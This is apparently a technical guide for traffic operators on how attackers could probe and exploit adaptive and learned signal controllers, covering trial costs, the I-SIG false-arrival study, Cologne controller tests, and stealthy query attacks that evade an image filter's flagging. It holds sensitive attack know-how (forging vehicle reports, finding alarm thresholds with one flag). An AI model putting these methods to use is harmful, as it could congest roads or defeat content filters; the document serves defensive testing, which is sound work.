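Every trial takes time. If a signal has a 90-second cycle and responds to an input once per cycle, a person can make at most 40 trials an hour. A driver who has to go round the block between trials may manage only a dozen. The simulated Cologne controller that Saleh and colleagues attacked picks a phase every ten seconds, so a bystander could watch 360 decisions an hour, but a trial meant to build up a queue would span several decisions. Attackers also can't run different trials at the same junction at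 once, as they could with queries to an online system, because the trials would spoil each other's results.

Most inputs also require someone to be at the junction. A person who stands on the same corner for weeks may attract attention and has to give up other work. Commuters avoid both problems because they are at the junction anyway. If a signal accepts input from an app, nobody has to be there, as the Dutch researchers showed when they remotely sent signals false reports of cyclists.

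Equipment is usually a one-off expense. The price of a radio transmitter, spread over thousands of trials, may come to a few cents each.

An attacker's legal risk depends on what they do in the trial. Pressing a crossing button and walking away is unlikely to bring a penalty. Stopping a car in a live lane may bring a fine, and imitating an ambulance's priority request is a crime in many places. This risk deters some people from trying the most powerful inputs, but does little to deter them from trying ordinary ones.

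Finally, the feedback is noisy, so a prober may miss an exploit that worked or believe in one that didn't.

### How many trials a search takes

Let p be the chance that a single trial reveals an exploit. If p is the same for every trial and the trials are independent, then:

mean number of trials to the first discovery = 1/p

chance of at least one discovery within N trials = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The second formula follows from the chance of failure. One trial fails with probability 1 − p, so N trials all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability of at least one discovery is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N.

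The figures below are illustrative. They use p = 1/10,000, a round number not measured on any real controller, and don't yet account for noise.

| Who is trying | Rate | Even chance of discovery | Mean | 95% chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One determined person | 40 trials an hour | 173 hours | 250 hours | 749 hours |
| Casual users of one junction | 200 trials a day | 35 days | 50 days | 150 days |
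| Casual users of 500 junctions that share one policy | 100,000 trials a day | 1.7 hours | 2.4 hours | 7.2 hours |

The average search time can make a system seem safer than it is, because if many people search, some will succeed much sooner. If a search takes 250 hours on average, which is more than six weeks of full-time work, one searcher in twenty would still succeed within 513 trials, or about 13 hours.

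A price can be put on the same search by adding up its parts:

cost = equipment + number of trials × (value of the time + chance of a penalty × size of the penalty)

If the determined person values an hour at $20, each 90-second trial costs 50 cents. A one-in-10,000 chance of a $500 fine on each trial would add 5 cents. At 55 cents a trial, the mean cost of the search is $5,500 plus equipment, which would put off a prankster but not somebody with a serious motive. The 200 casual users a day have almost no extra cost, because they would have been waiting at the light anyway.

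These estimates depend on p, which can differ enormously between inputs. In the experiments by Saleh and colleagues, an attacker who knew nothing about the controller and reported the longest queue allowed did as much damage as one who had studied the controller. Anyone would try that early, so for this input p is nearer to 1 than to 1/10,000. An exploit that depends on a rare combination of a bus, a button press and a half-full turning lane might have a p of one in a million, so the determined person would need 25,000 hours to find it.

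If an operator runs N independent trials and finds no exploit, it can be 95 percent confident that p is below about 3/N. Showing that p is below 1/10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without an exploit, or 750 hours at one junction, which is impractical on a street but easy in a simulator. This limit holds only for trials chosen the same way as the operator's, so an attacker who chooses better ones could find exploits more often.

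Trials in real searches are also not independent, so a search can take fewer or more trials than the calculation predicts. If exactly one of 10,000 tricks works, a methodical person who never repeats a trick needs about 5,000 trials on average, instead of the 10,000 that independent trials would take. Casual users often repeat trials. Two hundred commuters who each roll forward onto the loop every morning are all repeating the same trial, so finding an exploit that requires unusual behaviour may take far longer than the 50 days in the table.

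### When many junctions share one policy

The last row of the table assumes that all 500 junctions share a policy and react to a given trick in the same way, so the first exploit anyone finds works at all of them. If the junctions ran 500 different policies, each with its own exploit at the same odds, someone would still find one after 2.4 hours on average. But that exploit would work at only one junction, and the operator could switch that junction to a fixed plan while engineers investigated.

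Someone who triggers the exploit also has to realise what happened. Suppose only one in a hundred does, which lowers the effective p to one in a million. At a single junction with 200 trials a day, the mean time to a recognised discovery is then 5,000 days, or almost 14 years. Across 500 junctions running the same policy, it is ten days. Relying on nobody noticing could therefore be reasonable for a small town, but not for a vendor with a large fleet.

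Training a separate policy for each site protects against attacks less than it seems to. Saleh and colleagues repeated their attack on five controllers trained separately with the same recipe. With ten false vehicles per lane, the average wait rose from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds. It rose for all five controllers, to between 10.0 and 13.3 seconds. (According to the paper's limitations paragraph, all its results come from a single trained controller, which conflicts with this test.) The five controllers served the same simulated junction and read the same inputs, so the result doesn't show how a weakness would carry over to a different layout or another vendor's product. It suggests that retraining alone won't remove a weakness that comes from the controller's inputs.

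Sharing a policy also has advantages, because a vendor can test one policy much more thoroughly than 500 and repair every site with one update. A buyer should still ask how many junctions run the same policy, including those in other cities, because trials at any of them can help people find an exploit that works at the buyer's own junctions.

### The sceptic's case: noise hides exploits

So far, the estimates have assumed that a successful trial announces itself. A sceptic could reply that on a real street it rarely would, and the arithmetic supports this. Suppose the wait at a signal has a standard deviation of 20 seconds and a trick shortens it by 10 seconds. To tell the trick from luck, a prober has to compare waits with and without it. The standard formula for the number of trials in each group is:

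n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent significance level, so a useless trick passes the test one time in twenty. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power, so the test detects a real effect of this size four times in five. With the figures above, n = 2 × 7.84 × 4, or about 63. The prober needs 63 trials with the trick and 63 without, which takes just over three hours at 40 trials an hour.

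Three hours is a reasonable time to spend checking one suspected trick, but a long time to spend on each trick in a list. If one trick in 10,000 works and each takes 126 trials to check, the search needs about 1.26 million trials, or 31,500 hours. By chance, about 250 of 10,000 useless tricks would also appear to shorten the wait and another 250 to lengthen it, so the prober would have to pick out one real exploit from hundreds of false leads.

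Noise gives much weaker protection against large effects, because the number of trials needed, n, depends on the square of the ratio of noise to effect size. Confirming a trick that saves 40 seconds takes about four trials with the trick and four without, while confirming one that saves 5 seconds takes about 250 of each. Noise therefore best hides the exploits that do the least harm per use.

An attacker can also measure the share of green time on their approach, which is less noisy than the wait. When Saleh and colleagues sent false reports of ten extra vehicles per lane, that share rose from 46 to 66 percent. If each ten-second decision counts as one observation, telling these two shares apart takes about 93 decisions with the false report and 93 without, or roughly half an hour of watching the lights. Successive decisions depend on each other, so a careful test would take longer, but it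 would probably still be quicker than timing waits.

And not everyone needs proof. A driver who merely suspects that a trick works loses nothing by using it every morning.

### The reply: shared tricks and free simulators

The sceptic's estimate of 31,500 hours assumes that one person works alone and searches only on the street. A group could divide the work. If 126 people each reported one wait, with half of them using the trick, they would complete the comparison in one cycle each, though differences between their junctions would add some noise. Once somebody has confirmed a trick, other people only need to hear about it. Safe Street Rebel's TikTok demonstration spread the traffic cone trick this way. Groups also pass on tricks that don't work, so sharing doesn't replace testing.

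An attacker can save more effort by using a simulator. Saleh and colleagues did all their work in SUMO, a free and open-source traffic simulator, with a published model of the Cologne junction. In a simulator, an attacker can replay the same traffic with and without a trick, which removes most of the noise that makes street trials slow. The vehicles' paths in the two runs diverge once the lights change, so the attacker still needs a few repetitions with different random traffic; Saleh and colleagues used eight. Sixteen short, unobserved runs on a computer, eight with the trick and eight without, can then replace 126 trials on the street.

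Suppose that one in ten tricks that work in the simulator also works on the street. The attacker would have to test ten candidates on average to find one that works, which would take 1,260 street trials, or about 32 hours. Screening in the simulator would therefore cut the time at the junction by a factor of a thousand.

The simulator needs a controller that behaves like the real one. An attacker could obtain a copy of the product or train a surrogate on its observed decisions, as Saleh and colleagues did with two logged runs of normal traffic. If the surrogate is poor, or the simulated junction differs too much from the real one, fewer than one candidate exploit in ten will work on the real junction, and the attacker will need more trials there. No field case has been published, so the success rate on the street is unknown.

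AI agents reduce the labour of building the simulator and searching it, although the evidence is indirect. Using SUMO has long required knowledge of both transport and software, as *SimSkill* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains. *SUMO-MCP* (2025) presents a tool that sets up a simulation and compares signal timings from one plain-language request. In *SimSkill*, an agent based mainly on Claude Opus 5 practised with SUMO on a laptop for about 80 hours and wrote 150 reusable procedures, 30 of them for signals and intersections. These procedures raised success on new tasks by up to 25 percentage points, but they did not help every model, and a weaker one sometimes stopped before checking its work. Broader evaluations also favour the attacker, but they are imprecise. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take a person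 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* points out that METR's later figure of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview refers to a 50 percent success rate on software tasks only. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from company data that agents manage much less on real research work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports a test on speeding up the training of a language model, in which six agents were cheaper than people only up to budgets of between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model. None of these evaluations asked an agent to find an exploit in a traffic signal. An operator should nevertheless assume that a person without traffic training can now get a usable model of a junction and search it with little labour, while confirming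 the result on the street takes as long as it did before.

### Suspicious trials cost more than ordinary ones

The cost formula above treats every trial alike. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this is wrong for systems built to catch bad inputs, such as a filter that blocks nude pictures. If the filter accepts a picture, the sender has lost almost nothing. If it flags the picture, the platform may restrict or close the account. They therefore count two kinds of cost:

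cost = (all queries × base cost) + (flagged queries × cost of being flagged)

In measurements of existing attacks on an image classifier, between 50 and 84 percent of the queries were flagged. Much of this comes from how the attacks search. To find the point at which the filter stops flagging a picture, many of them try the middle of the range, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on. This keeps the total number of queries low, but about half of the guesses get flagged.

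The remedy comes from a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can be dropped without breaking. With one egg, the only sure way is to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time. A flagged query is the equivalent of a broken egg. Repeatedly halving a range of 10,000 steps takes about 14 queries, of which about seven are flagged. Climbing one step at a time may take up to 10,000 queries, but only one is flagged. If two flags are acceptable, the searcher can climb 100 steps at a time until a query is flagged, then search the last 100 one by one, which takes up to about 200 queries.

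The same method would work against an alarm at a junction. If an operator's software raises an alarm when it receives reports of more than a certain number of vehicles on one approach, an attacker can find the limit by adding one false vehicle at a time, setting off only one alarm. An operator who sees one alarm, followed by reports that stay just under the limit, should consider that an attacker may already have found it.

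Debenedetti and colleagues tested their approach on a commercial picture filter, using 200 images. The stealthy version of one attack needed 79 flagged queries instead of 172, although the total number of queries rose from 225 to 311. If a platform restricted accounts for a day after seven violations, as Facebook did, the attacker would need about 12 accounts instead of 25. These account numbers are calculated, because the filter in the test did not penalise anyone. The researchers guessed from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one.

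Ordinary queries can still use up many accounts or a lot of time. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) point out in *Rewriting the Budget* that some stealthy attacks make about a million ordinary queries for every hundred flagged ones. On X, formerly Twitter, a hundred flagged posts might use up ten accounts. A million ordinary posts would use up about 400 if the attacker opened a new account each time one reached the limit of 2,400 posts a day. With a single account, the posts would take more than a year.

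The framework works for any ratio of the two costs. If a flagged query costs nine times as much as an ordinary one, the search tests a point one tenth of the way into the range from the safe side, instead of halfway. The method becomes ordinary halving when the costs are equal and the one-egg climb when the ratio is infinite. At a ratio of 1,000, halving costs about 2.5 times as much as the adjusted search. The method, combined with a similar change to another part of the attack, improved results by up to 40 percent in some settings.

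Eykholt and colleagues doubt that such savings would be enough. They argue that even a few hundred bad queries are plenty to alert a defender, and that the queries in a typical attack are easy to spot because they resemble each other and arrive in quick succession. They concede that an attacker can mix in harmless queries or spread the work over several users, though this takes more time and money. An attacker can also train an imitation on harmless queries alone and do the rest offline, where the defender can't monitor it.

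This criticism is convincing for a picture filter, which exists to label some inputs as bad, but a signal controller applies no such label. It registers the same button press whether someone means to cross or is experimenting, so unless the operator adds a check, no trial is flagged and the second half of the formula is zero.

A check slows the attacker only on trials that fail it. Suppose a cycling app blocks an account for a day after an implausible report, such as a cyclist moving at 80 kilometres an hour. With 90-second signal cycles, each block delays the attacker by as long as 960 ordinary trials, which is close to the ratio that Debenedetti and colleagues guessed for social media. In the earlier search of 10,000 trials, with one account working round the clock, the blocks alone would last 5,000 days if half the reports were implausible. If every report were plausible, the search would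 take about ten days, the same as without the check.

An operator can therefore make suspicious trials harder but not ordinary ones, because honest users would face the same obstacles. If a crossing button ignored the fourth press in an hour, it would slow down an attacker, but it would also leave the fourth pedestrian without a signal to cross. Randomly varying the timings would make tricks harder to confirm. Doubling the standard deviation to 40 seconds would raise the number of trials needed to detect a 10-second effect from 63 to about 250 with the trick, and the same number without it. But it would also make everyone's wait less predictable and do little to hide an exploit with a large effect.

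The operator can add this information to the inventory. The rates below are rough estimates for a 90-second cycle.

| Input | Trials an hour | Main cost to the attacker | Trials the operator can make more expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push button | 40 | Standing at the junction | Almost none |
| Car on a loop | About 12 if the driver goes round the block | Time and fuel | Long or illegal stops |
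| Phone app | 40, possibly from anywhere | Very little | Implausible movements; reports from many new accounts |
| Connected-vehicle message | 40 | A radio and a credential | Reports that conflict with other detectors |
| Emergency priority request | 40 or fewer | A transmitter and the risk of prosecution | Requests from unregistered vehicles |

An operator should assume that the public can run unlimited trials on the button and the loop. Money for deterring those trials would be better spent on finding the exploits first and limiting the damage they can do.

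## Try every false input when the choices are few

An operator who wants to find exploits before the public does should start with inputs that can take only a limited number of false values. A computer can try each one and record the worst result. This exhaustive search works even if nobody on the team can guess what an attacker would try.

In 2018, Chen, Yin and colleagues tried every false arrival that a single vehicle could report to I-SIG, the Intelligent Traffic Signal System, in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*. The US Department of Transportation sponsored I-SIG, which set the lights using radio reports from connected vehicles. It was an adaptive optimiser, not a learned controller. At real intersections in Anthem, Arizona, and Palo Alto, California, it had cut total delay by 26.6 percent. I-SIG never came into wide use, so the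 study is useful today as a lesson in testing rather than as a warning about current signals.

### From vehicle reports to a signal plan

A roadside computer collected the reports from equipped vehicles, discarded any from outside the mapped area of the intersection, and estimated how many seconds each vehicle needed to reach the stop line.

It entered the results in an arrival table, with a column for each of the eight phases and a row for each whole second from 0 to 130. Each cell held the number of vehicles due at the stop line in that phase after that many seconds. For example, a car due at the northbound stop line in 12 seconds added one to row 12 of its phase's column. Cars already stopped in the queue counted in row 0.

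The planner used this table to look for the timings with the least total delay. It planned in stages, one for the through and left-turn phases of one road and the next for those of the other road. It skipped any phase that had no vehicles. It applied the green times for the first stage only, then made a new plan with fresh data.

By default, each plan covered two stages, which is one full cycle of the lights. Some vehicles might not get through a green light in that time, so I-SIG picked the plans that left the fewest vehicles unserved and compared delay only among those.

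### All 1,048 false arrivals

The attacker in the study has one equipped vehicle, perhaps parked at a nearby petrol station, and falsifies the position and speed in its reports. The vehicle still uses its true identity, so digital signatures do not stop the attack.

A false report of this kind adds one vehicle to one cell of the arrival table. The table has 131 rows and 8 columns, so the attacker has 131 × 8 = 1,048 choices. A vehicle can claim far more combinations of position and speed than that, but I-SIG rounded arrival times to whole seconds, so many of them had the same effect. Anyone planning a similar test should look for this sort of rounding first.

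The researchers then worked through the choices:

1. They simulated three hours of traffic at a typical four-way intersection, at 70 percent of its capacity, and saved a snapshot each time I-SIG had to make a plan. This gave them 873 snapshots.
2. They ran I-SIG on each snapshot without a false report.
3. They added each possible false arrival in turn and ran I-SIG again.
4. They calculated the total delay under each plan, leaving out the false vehicle.
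5. For each snapshot, they kept the false report that caused the most delay.

That comes to 873 × 1,048, or about 915,000 runs with a false report. Trying every option on one snapshot took an average of 24.5 minutes on a single processor core, so all the runs would take one core about 15 days, or 100 cores less than four hours. The same number of trials on a street, at 40 an hour non-stop, would take more than two and a half years.

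In 99.9 percent of the snapshots, at least one false report increased the delay. The worst report raised total delay by 68.1 percent on average. This was 1,079 seconds, or roughly ten seconds for each of the hundred or so vehicles. To compare this with the benefit of I-SIG, set the delay without the system at 100:

delay with I-SIG = 100 − 26.6 = 73.4

delay with I-SIG and the worst false report = 73.4 × 1.681 = 123.4

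One vehicle could therefore turn a 26.6 percent reduction in delay into a 23.4 percent increase. Raising delay by about 36 percent would be enough to cancel the benefit, since 100 ÷ 73.4 ≈ 1.36. The comparison is rough because the 26.6 percent comes from earlier tests of I-SIG, while the 68.1 percent increase comes from single moments at a simulated intersection, with delays estimated by the planner's own queue formula.

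### Why the last vehicle set the green time

In every snapshot where the attack worked, the most harmful false report was of a vehicle that would arrive very late. To see why, suppose the north–south green would normally end after 15 seconds, and a false report then adds a car 40 seconds away.

A two-stage plan includes each phase only once, so the planner has only one chance to serve that car. If the green ends at 15 seconds, the car goes unserved. I-SIG ranks any plan that serves every vehicle above one that doesn't, regardless of delay, so it holds the green until the car is due. If 12 real cars are waiting on the other road, each waits 25 seconds longer, which adds 300 seconds of delay in total.

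The signal hardware enforced a maximum green time, but this did not prevent the attack because every green stayed within the permitted limits. When the phase with the false vehicle reached its maximum, the planner also lengthened the phases before it so that its green came later.

Chen and colleagues call this the "last vehicle advantage". I-SIG's developers told them that it planned only two stages ahead because the roadside computer had to finish each plan within the minimum green, typically five to seven seconds. Planning two stages took 1.2 seconds or less in 95 percent of cases, but planning three took more than three seconds, which the developers thought too risky. *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic Signal* (2020), a later study of attacks on I-SIG, also attributes the two-stage limit to the computer's capacity.

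The developers had also found that planning further ahead brought little benefit. In the researchers' snapshots without an attack, two-stage planning caused only 6.5 percent more delay than five-stage planning. The default setting would have passed an acceptance test that used only honest traffic.

### What more planning stages repaired

With four stages, each phase appears twice, so the planner can serve a late vehicle during the second green. With five stages, a late arrival was never the most harmful false report, and the worst false arrivals raised delay by 11.5 percent on average. On the same scale as before, delay under attack would be 73.4 × 1.115 = 81.8, so using I-SIG would still be better than not using it.

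Two tricks caused most of the remaining harm. The attacker could falsely report a vehicle in a phase that the planner would otherwise have skipped, which wasted at least seven seconds on an empty lane, or one due to arrive just after a green would have ended, which usually extended that green by up to four seconds. Together these tricks raised delay by 10.1 percent. False reports that followed no clear pattern added another 1.4 points, and a tester who tried only suspected tricks would probably have missed them.

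These results assume that every vehicle sends reports. When fewer than 95 percent did, I-SIG estimated where the others were, which created a second weakness. To estimate a queue, the software found the farthest stopped vehicle that was sending reports and treated the lane as full from there to the stop line, with one car every 6.56 metres. An attacker could report a car stopped near the far end of an empty 300-metre lane, and the software would add about 45 nonexistent cars.

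The attacker had about 250 false queues to choose from, and the researchers tried them all with 25, 50 and 75 percent of vehicles equipped. The worst false queue raised delay by between 32 and 35 percent on average, whether the planner looked two stages ahead or five. Looking further ahead could not help, because the error was in the count, and a planner should favour 45 cars over a handful.

Chen and colleagues write that false queues, like false arrivals, can completely reverse the benefit of I-SIG. This slightly overstates the effect of a single false queue. I-SIG cuts delay to 73.4% of what it would be without the system, and a single false queue then raises it by 35%, to about 99%, which only cancels the benefit. Repeated false queues did far more damage.

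### An hour of repeated attacks

To test a sustained attack, the researchers modelled a real intersection near the University of Michigan. They filmed it from 4 to 5 pm on 16 May 2017, counted the cars, and used the counts to set the traffic in the simulator. For an hour, the simulated attacker could send a false report every time I-SIG made a plan. The researchers ran each setting three times.

Trying every possible report takes a four-processor laptop about eight minutes, but a live attacker has about five seconds to choose one. The attacker can instead try only the few reports that an earlier exhaustive search found to be worth trying. Against two-stage planning, an average of 3.8 trials per snapshot was enough to raise delay by 68.0 percent, almost as much as the full search did. An attacker could have run the full search in advance because the I-SIG software was open source.

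| Stages planned | Vehicles equipped | False report | Average rise in delay, one report | Rise in delay, one hour of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two (default) | 100% | Arrival | 68.1% | 66.7% |
| Five | 100% | Arrival | 11.5% | 4.8% |
| Two (default) | 75% | Arrival | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Two (default) | 75% | Queue | 32.7% | Not tested |
| Five | 75% | Arrival | 10.6% | Not tested |
| Five | 75% | Queue | 33.5% | 181.6% |

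Searching single snapshots predicted the harm over the hour well under the default setting, but it overestimated the harm from false arrivals under five-stage planning. Those false arrivals depended on details such as a phase being empty, and a real car could arrive in that phase during the five seconds between the attacker's choice and the new plan.

The search underestimated the harm from false queues by a factor of more than five. Unlike two-stage planning, five-stage planning could postpone some vehicles to a later green, and the next false report could then delay them again. So although five-stage planning repaired the first weakness, it left I-SIG open to the most damaging attack in the study. That attack raised delay by 193.3 percent when half the vehicles were equipped.

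The worst jam the researchers describe in detail came from a run with five-stage planning and 75 percent of vehicles equipped. Left-turning cars filled their short lane and spilled into the through lanes. The real and false vehicles in the through lanes together made a queue of more than 80, so the planner gave the left turn only its minimum green. The left-turn lane then barely emptied, and the cars spilling out of it blocked the whole approach.

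The jam began less than 19 minutes into the hour. The first blockage cleared after ten minutes, but another formed within a minute, and blockages kept clearing and forming again until the hour ended. Nearly 600 vehicles arrived on that approach during the jam. About half took almost three minutes to make a trip that normally took half a minute, and 22 percent took more than seven.

Nobody has reproduced the jam on a real road. The researchers explain on their project page, *Congestion Attack on CV-based Traffic Signal Control*, that cost and ethics ruled out a test with hundreds of real vehicles. Real drivers might turn round or choose another route, which could make a real jam shorter than the simulated one.

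### The proposed repairs

Chen and colleagues suggested faster roadside computers, so that the planner could look further ahead. This should be easier now than in 2018, but the one-hour results show that it would work poorly on its own while many vehicles remain unequipped. A cheaper change might be to let the planner leave a vehicle unserved if serving it would delay the others too much, but the researchers did not test this.

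They thought the most urgent need was a better method for the years when only some vehicles have the radios. They cited an estimate that it would take 25 to 30 years after a rule requiring the radios in new cars for 95 percent of vehicles to have them. They did not offer a finished method, and they warned that any controller with few reports to work from will be more sensitive to each one.

They also proposed comparing the reports with sensors that the road agency controls, such as the loops many intersections already have under the stop line. A loop could show that no car is waiting at the front of a lane where I-SIG has inferred a queue of 45. It could not disprove a report of a car still 40 seconds away, so checking for false late arrivals would require detectors farther back.

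### What became of I-SIG

When the study came out, the project page described I-SIG as under deployment in Tampa and New York City. Both cities were in a federal pilot programme for connected vehicles, but the later evaluations do not show I-SIG controlling public traffic in either.

The Tampa team planned to use I-SIG to ease morning queues and improve traffic flow downtown. *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program Independent Evaluation* (Balke and Simek, 2022) lists it as "planned but not deployed" because the team could not get the software and the signal controllers to work together. In testing, the software also estimated queue lengths incorrectly. No attacker caused this fault, but it affected the same kind of estimate that the Michigan researchers had manipulated.

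The pilot fitted radios to about 1,000 private vehicles. That was too few to measure queues, so the team used cameras and radar to estimate the position of the last car in line, according to ITS Digest's *Keeping the Green Wave Going*. The team postponed I-SIG to a final phase. *Connected Vehicle Pilot Project Review* (Frey, 2022), a set of closing slides, gives results from that phase for warnings and advice to drivers, but none for signal control. THEA, the expressway authority that ran the pilot, ended it on 30 September 2022.

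New York used only the data collection part of the idea. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, the city planned to measure travel times from vehicle messages and check whether its existing adaptive signals could use those times. In a companion evaluation of the New York pilot, Balke and Simek (2022) found that none of the pilot's applications directly affected traffic flow.

Neither evaluation cites the Michigan findings as a reason for leaving out I-SIG. The record therefore can't show whether the weaknesses would have survived a full deployment or whether anyone would have exploited them.

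### What an exhaustive search proves

For a given snapshot, an exhaustive search proves that no other single false arrival would have done more harm, by the chosen measure, than the one it finds. A random search can only show that a worse one is unlikely.

The snapshots are still a sample. If none of the 873 had been vulnerable, the 3/N rule would have put the share of vulnerable moments below about 0.34 percent, with 95 percent confidence. That bound would be optimistic, because snapshots from the same hour resemble each other, and it would apply only to similar traffic at a similar intersection. An operator should take snapshots from its own junctions, including quiet nights, rush hours and days with a lane closed.

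The result also depends on the measure of harm. Chen and colleagues used total delay, so their search could have missed a report that kept one pedestrian waiting for ten minutes while everyone else moved freely. An operator can score the same runs again for the longest individual wait, or for delay to buses and ambulances, with little extra computation.

Exhaustive search soon becomes impractical when an attacker can combine reports. The figures below use the study's average of about 1.4 seconds per option.

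| What the attacker can send | Combinations for one snapshot | Time on one core |
|---|---|---|
| One false arrival | 1,048 | 24.5 minutes |
| Two false arrivals in the same plan | About 550,000 | 9 days |
| Three false arrivals in the same plan | About 192 million | 8.6 years |
| One false arrival in each of five successive plans | About 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 56 million years |

A large computer can still try every false input for two vehicles if the operator tests only a few snapshots. Sequences caused the worst jam in the study, but they are much harder to test exhaustively, and the last row doesn't even include the time needed to simulate the traffic between plans.

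The results for single reports can shorten the search. Of the 250 or so false queues, the longest for each of the eight phases did almost all the harm the full set could do. Trying only those eight in each of five successive plans gives 8⁵ = 32,768 sequences, or about 13 hours of planning time for each starting point. But the shorter search is no longer a proof, because a report that does nothing alone might do harm when it follows another.

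Exhaustive search suits inputs with few possible values, such as a crossing button or a priority request, at least one cycle at a time, but it is poorly suited to a learned controller that reads many numbers at once. The simulated Cologne controller reads queues in eight lanes, so an attacker who can add zero to ten false vehicles to each lane has 11⁸, or about 214 million, choices for a single ten-second decision.

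## Test a learned controller with simple rules, then with trained attackers

A tester can't try all 214 million combinations, so somebody has to choose which false inputs to try. The cheapest tests should come first. They may already show that a controller is unfit for use, and their results give the more elaborate tests a score to beat. A workable order is:

1. Random inputs. The tester falsifies the public inputs by random amounts, within the limits an attacker would face.
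2. One-line rules. The tester repeats a fixed trick, such as always claiming as many vehicles as the input allows.
3. A surrogate-based attack. The tester trains an imitation of the controller on its observed decisions, uses the imitation to work out which false inputs would change a decision, and sends those to the real controller.
4. A trained adversary. Attack software uses reinforcement learning to find the false inputs that do the most harm.
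5. Full access to the weights. The tester calculates from the controller's own neural network how each input shifts its choice. A stranger shouldn't have the weights, but the vendor does, and this test estimates what someone with a stolen copy could do.

The first four tests need a copy of the controller that runs in a simulator. The last test also needs the vendor to give testers access to the controller's internals.

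### Invented vehicles at a Cologne junction

Saleh and colleagues ran all of these tests on their simulated Cologne controller except the one with a trained adversary. The controller gets queue lengths and waiting times from radio reports covering two lanes on each of the four approaches. When it changes phase, the first three of the ten seconds are yellow.

The attacker controls the reports for one approach, either through a compromised reporting unit or with a transmitter that imitates several vehicles. The attacker sees only that approach's traffic and the phase the controller picks.

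The researchers allowed only false reports that someone at the roadside could plausibly send. The attacker can invent up to ten vehicles in each of two lanes, but can't erase real vehicles or alter another approach's reports. The attacker also can't change the reported waiting times, although falsifying them would only have helped the attack. These limits cut the choices for one decision from 214 million to 11 × 11 = 121. A tester could try all 121 for a single decision, but the harm builds up over many consecutive decisions.

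The table gives average waits in seconds over eight simulated runs. The overall figure covers every vehicle in the simulation, while the next two columns cover only the lanes under signal control, so the overall figure is not their average.

| False reports | Overall, 10 per lane | Attacker's approach, 10 per lane | Other approaches, 10 per lane | Overall, 20 per lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
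| Random number of vehicles | 9.8 | 1.1 | 9.2 | 16.2 |
| Always the maximum | 17.5 | 2.1 | 18.3 | 28.4 |
| Chosen with a surrogate | 15.4 | 1.7 | 14.8 | 27.2 |

In a separate set of ten runs, with ten invented vehicles per lane, the surrogate attack raised the average wait to 16.4 seconds. An attacker with the same limits but full access to the weights raised it to 17.0 seconds. Without those limits, the attacker with full access raised it to 56.4 seconds.

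The ranking of these attacks depends on what the attacker wants. Always claiming the maximum did the most harm to everyone else but hardly shortened the wait on the attacker's own approach. Random claims, which were usually smaller, halved that wait. A driver who just wants a quick green may therefore do better with a smaller false claim. Each test should record the wait on the attacker's approach as well as the overall average, because a shorter wait is what would tempt ordinary drivers.

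One of the more elaborate attacks, taken from earlier research, failed completely. It acts only when the controller is close to choosing a different phase. This controller rarely was, so the attack falsified only about 4 percent of decisions and left the average wait at 5.2 seconds. The researchers say the attack would need retuning for each setting. A tester who tried only this attack would have passed a controller that a one-line rule could defeat.

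Fake vehicles lengthened waits proportionally more when traffic was light. With 20 percent less traffic, 20 fake vehicles per lane raised the average wait about sevenfold, from 2.9 to 20.9 seconds. With 20 percent more traffic, they raised it about threefold, from 8.3 to 26.3 seconds. An acceptance test that covers only rush hour would therefore understate the relative effect of a few false reports.

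### Why knowing the controller helped so little

The attacker can alter only the queue lengths in their own two lanes, and can only raise them, so they don't need a model of the controller to know which direction to change them. Using the surrogate or the weights mostly led the attacker to raise both numbers to the limit, which the one-line rule does from the start.

The surrogate's accuracy also made little difference to the harm the attacks did. A surrogate trained on one approach predicted the controller's choice 79 percent of the time, and one trained on the full report predicted it 99 percent of the time. At ten vehicles per lane, attacks based on the first did 15.4 seconds of harm and attacks based on the second did 16.7. At twenty, the figures were 27.2 and 26.7 seconds.

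Random claims did less harm probably because they left much of the allowance unused. If the random rule draws evenly between zero and the limit, it claims half the limit on average. Consistent with this, random claims of up to 20 vehicles, which would average ten, produced a wait of 16.2 seconds, close to the 17.5 seconds from always claiming ten.

Without the limits, an attacker could change all 16 numbers in either direction and so hide a real queue on another road. At a real junction, the attacker would need to control whatever unit gathers the reports from all four approaches. The difference between 17.0 and 56.4 seconds is how much an operator gains by keeping one compromised unit from rewriting every approach's data.

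Knowledge should also matter more when the attacker has more options. If one person could falsify queue reports, button presses and bus requests at the same junction, the most damaging combination might be far from obvious, and a surrogate could help find it. Even in Cologne, the surrogate let the attacker falsify reports at 77 percent of decisions instead of all of them, which would make the attack a little harder to notice.

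### How much the Cologne results can support

The study simulates one intersection, and it had been submitted for publication but had not yet appeared in a journal or at a conference. The attack also needs a compromised reporting channel, so a driver with neither a transmitter nor stolen credentials can't carry it out. At a junction that counts vehicles with loops, nobody can add ten fake cars to the count by radio. The results apply to controllers that trust vehicle reports without checking them against another source.

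The controller in the table was also easier to attack than most of the others. It averaged 15.4 seconds under the surrogate attack at ten vehicles per lane, while the five separately trained controllers averaged 11.9. The 11.9-second average is the better figure for planning, but the paper gives inconsistent counts of the controllers tested, so an operator should wait for a corrected version or repeat the test before relying on it.

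A fixed timing plan produced an average wait of 38.9 seconds at the same junction. An attacker who always claimed the maximum number of invented vehicles, even when that was 20 per lane, raised the learned controller's average wait only to 28.4 seconds. On these figures, a city would be better off with the learned controller under this constant attack than with the fixed plan and no attack. Only the attacker with no limits made waits under the learned controller longer than under the fixed plan.

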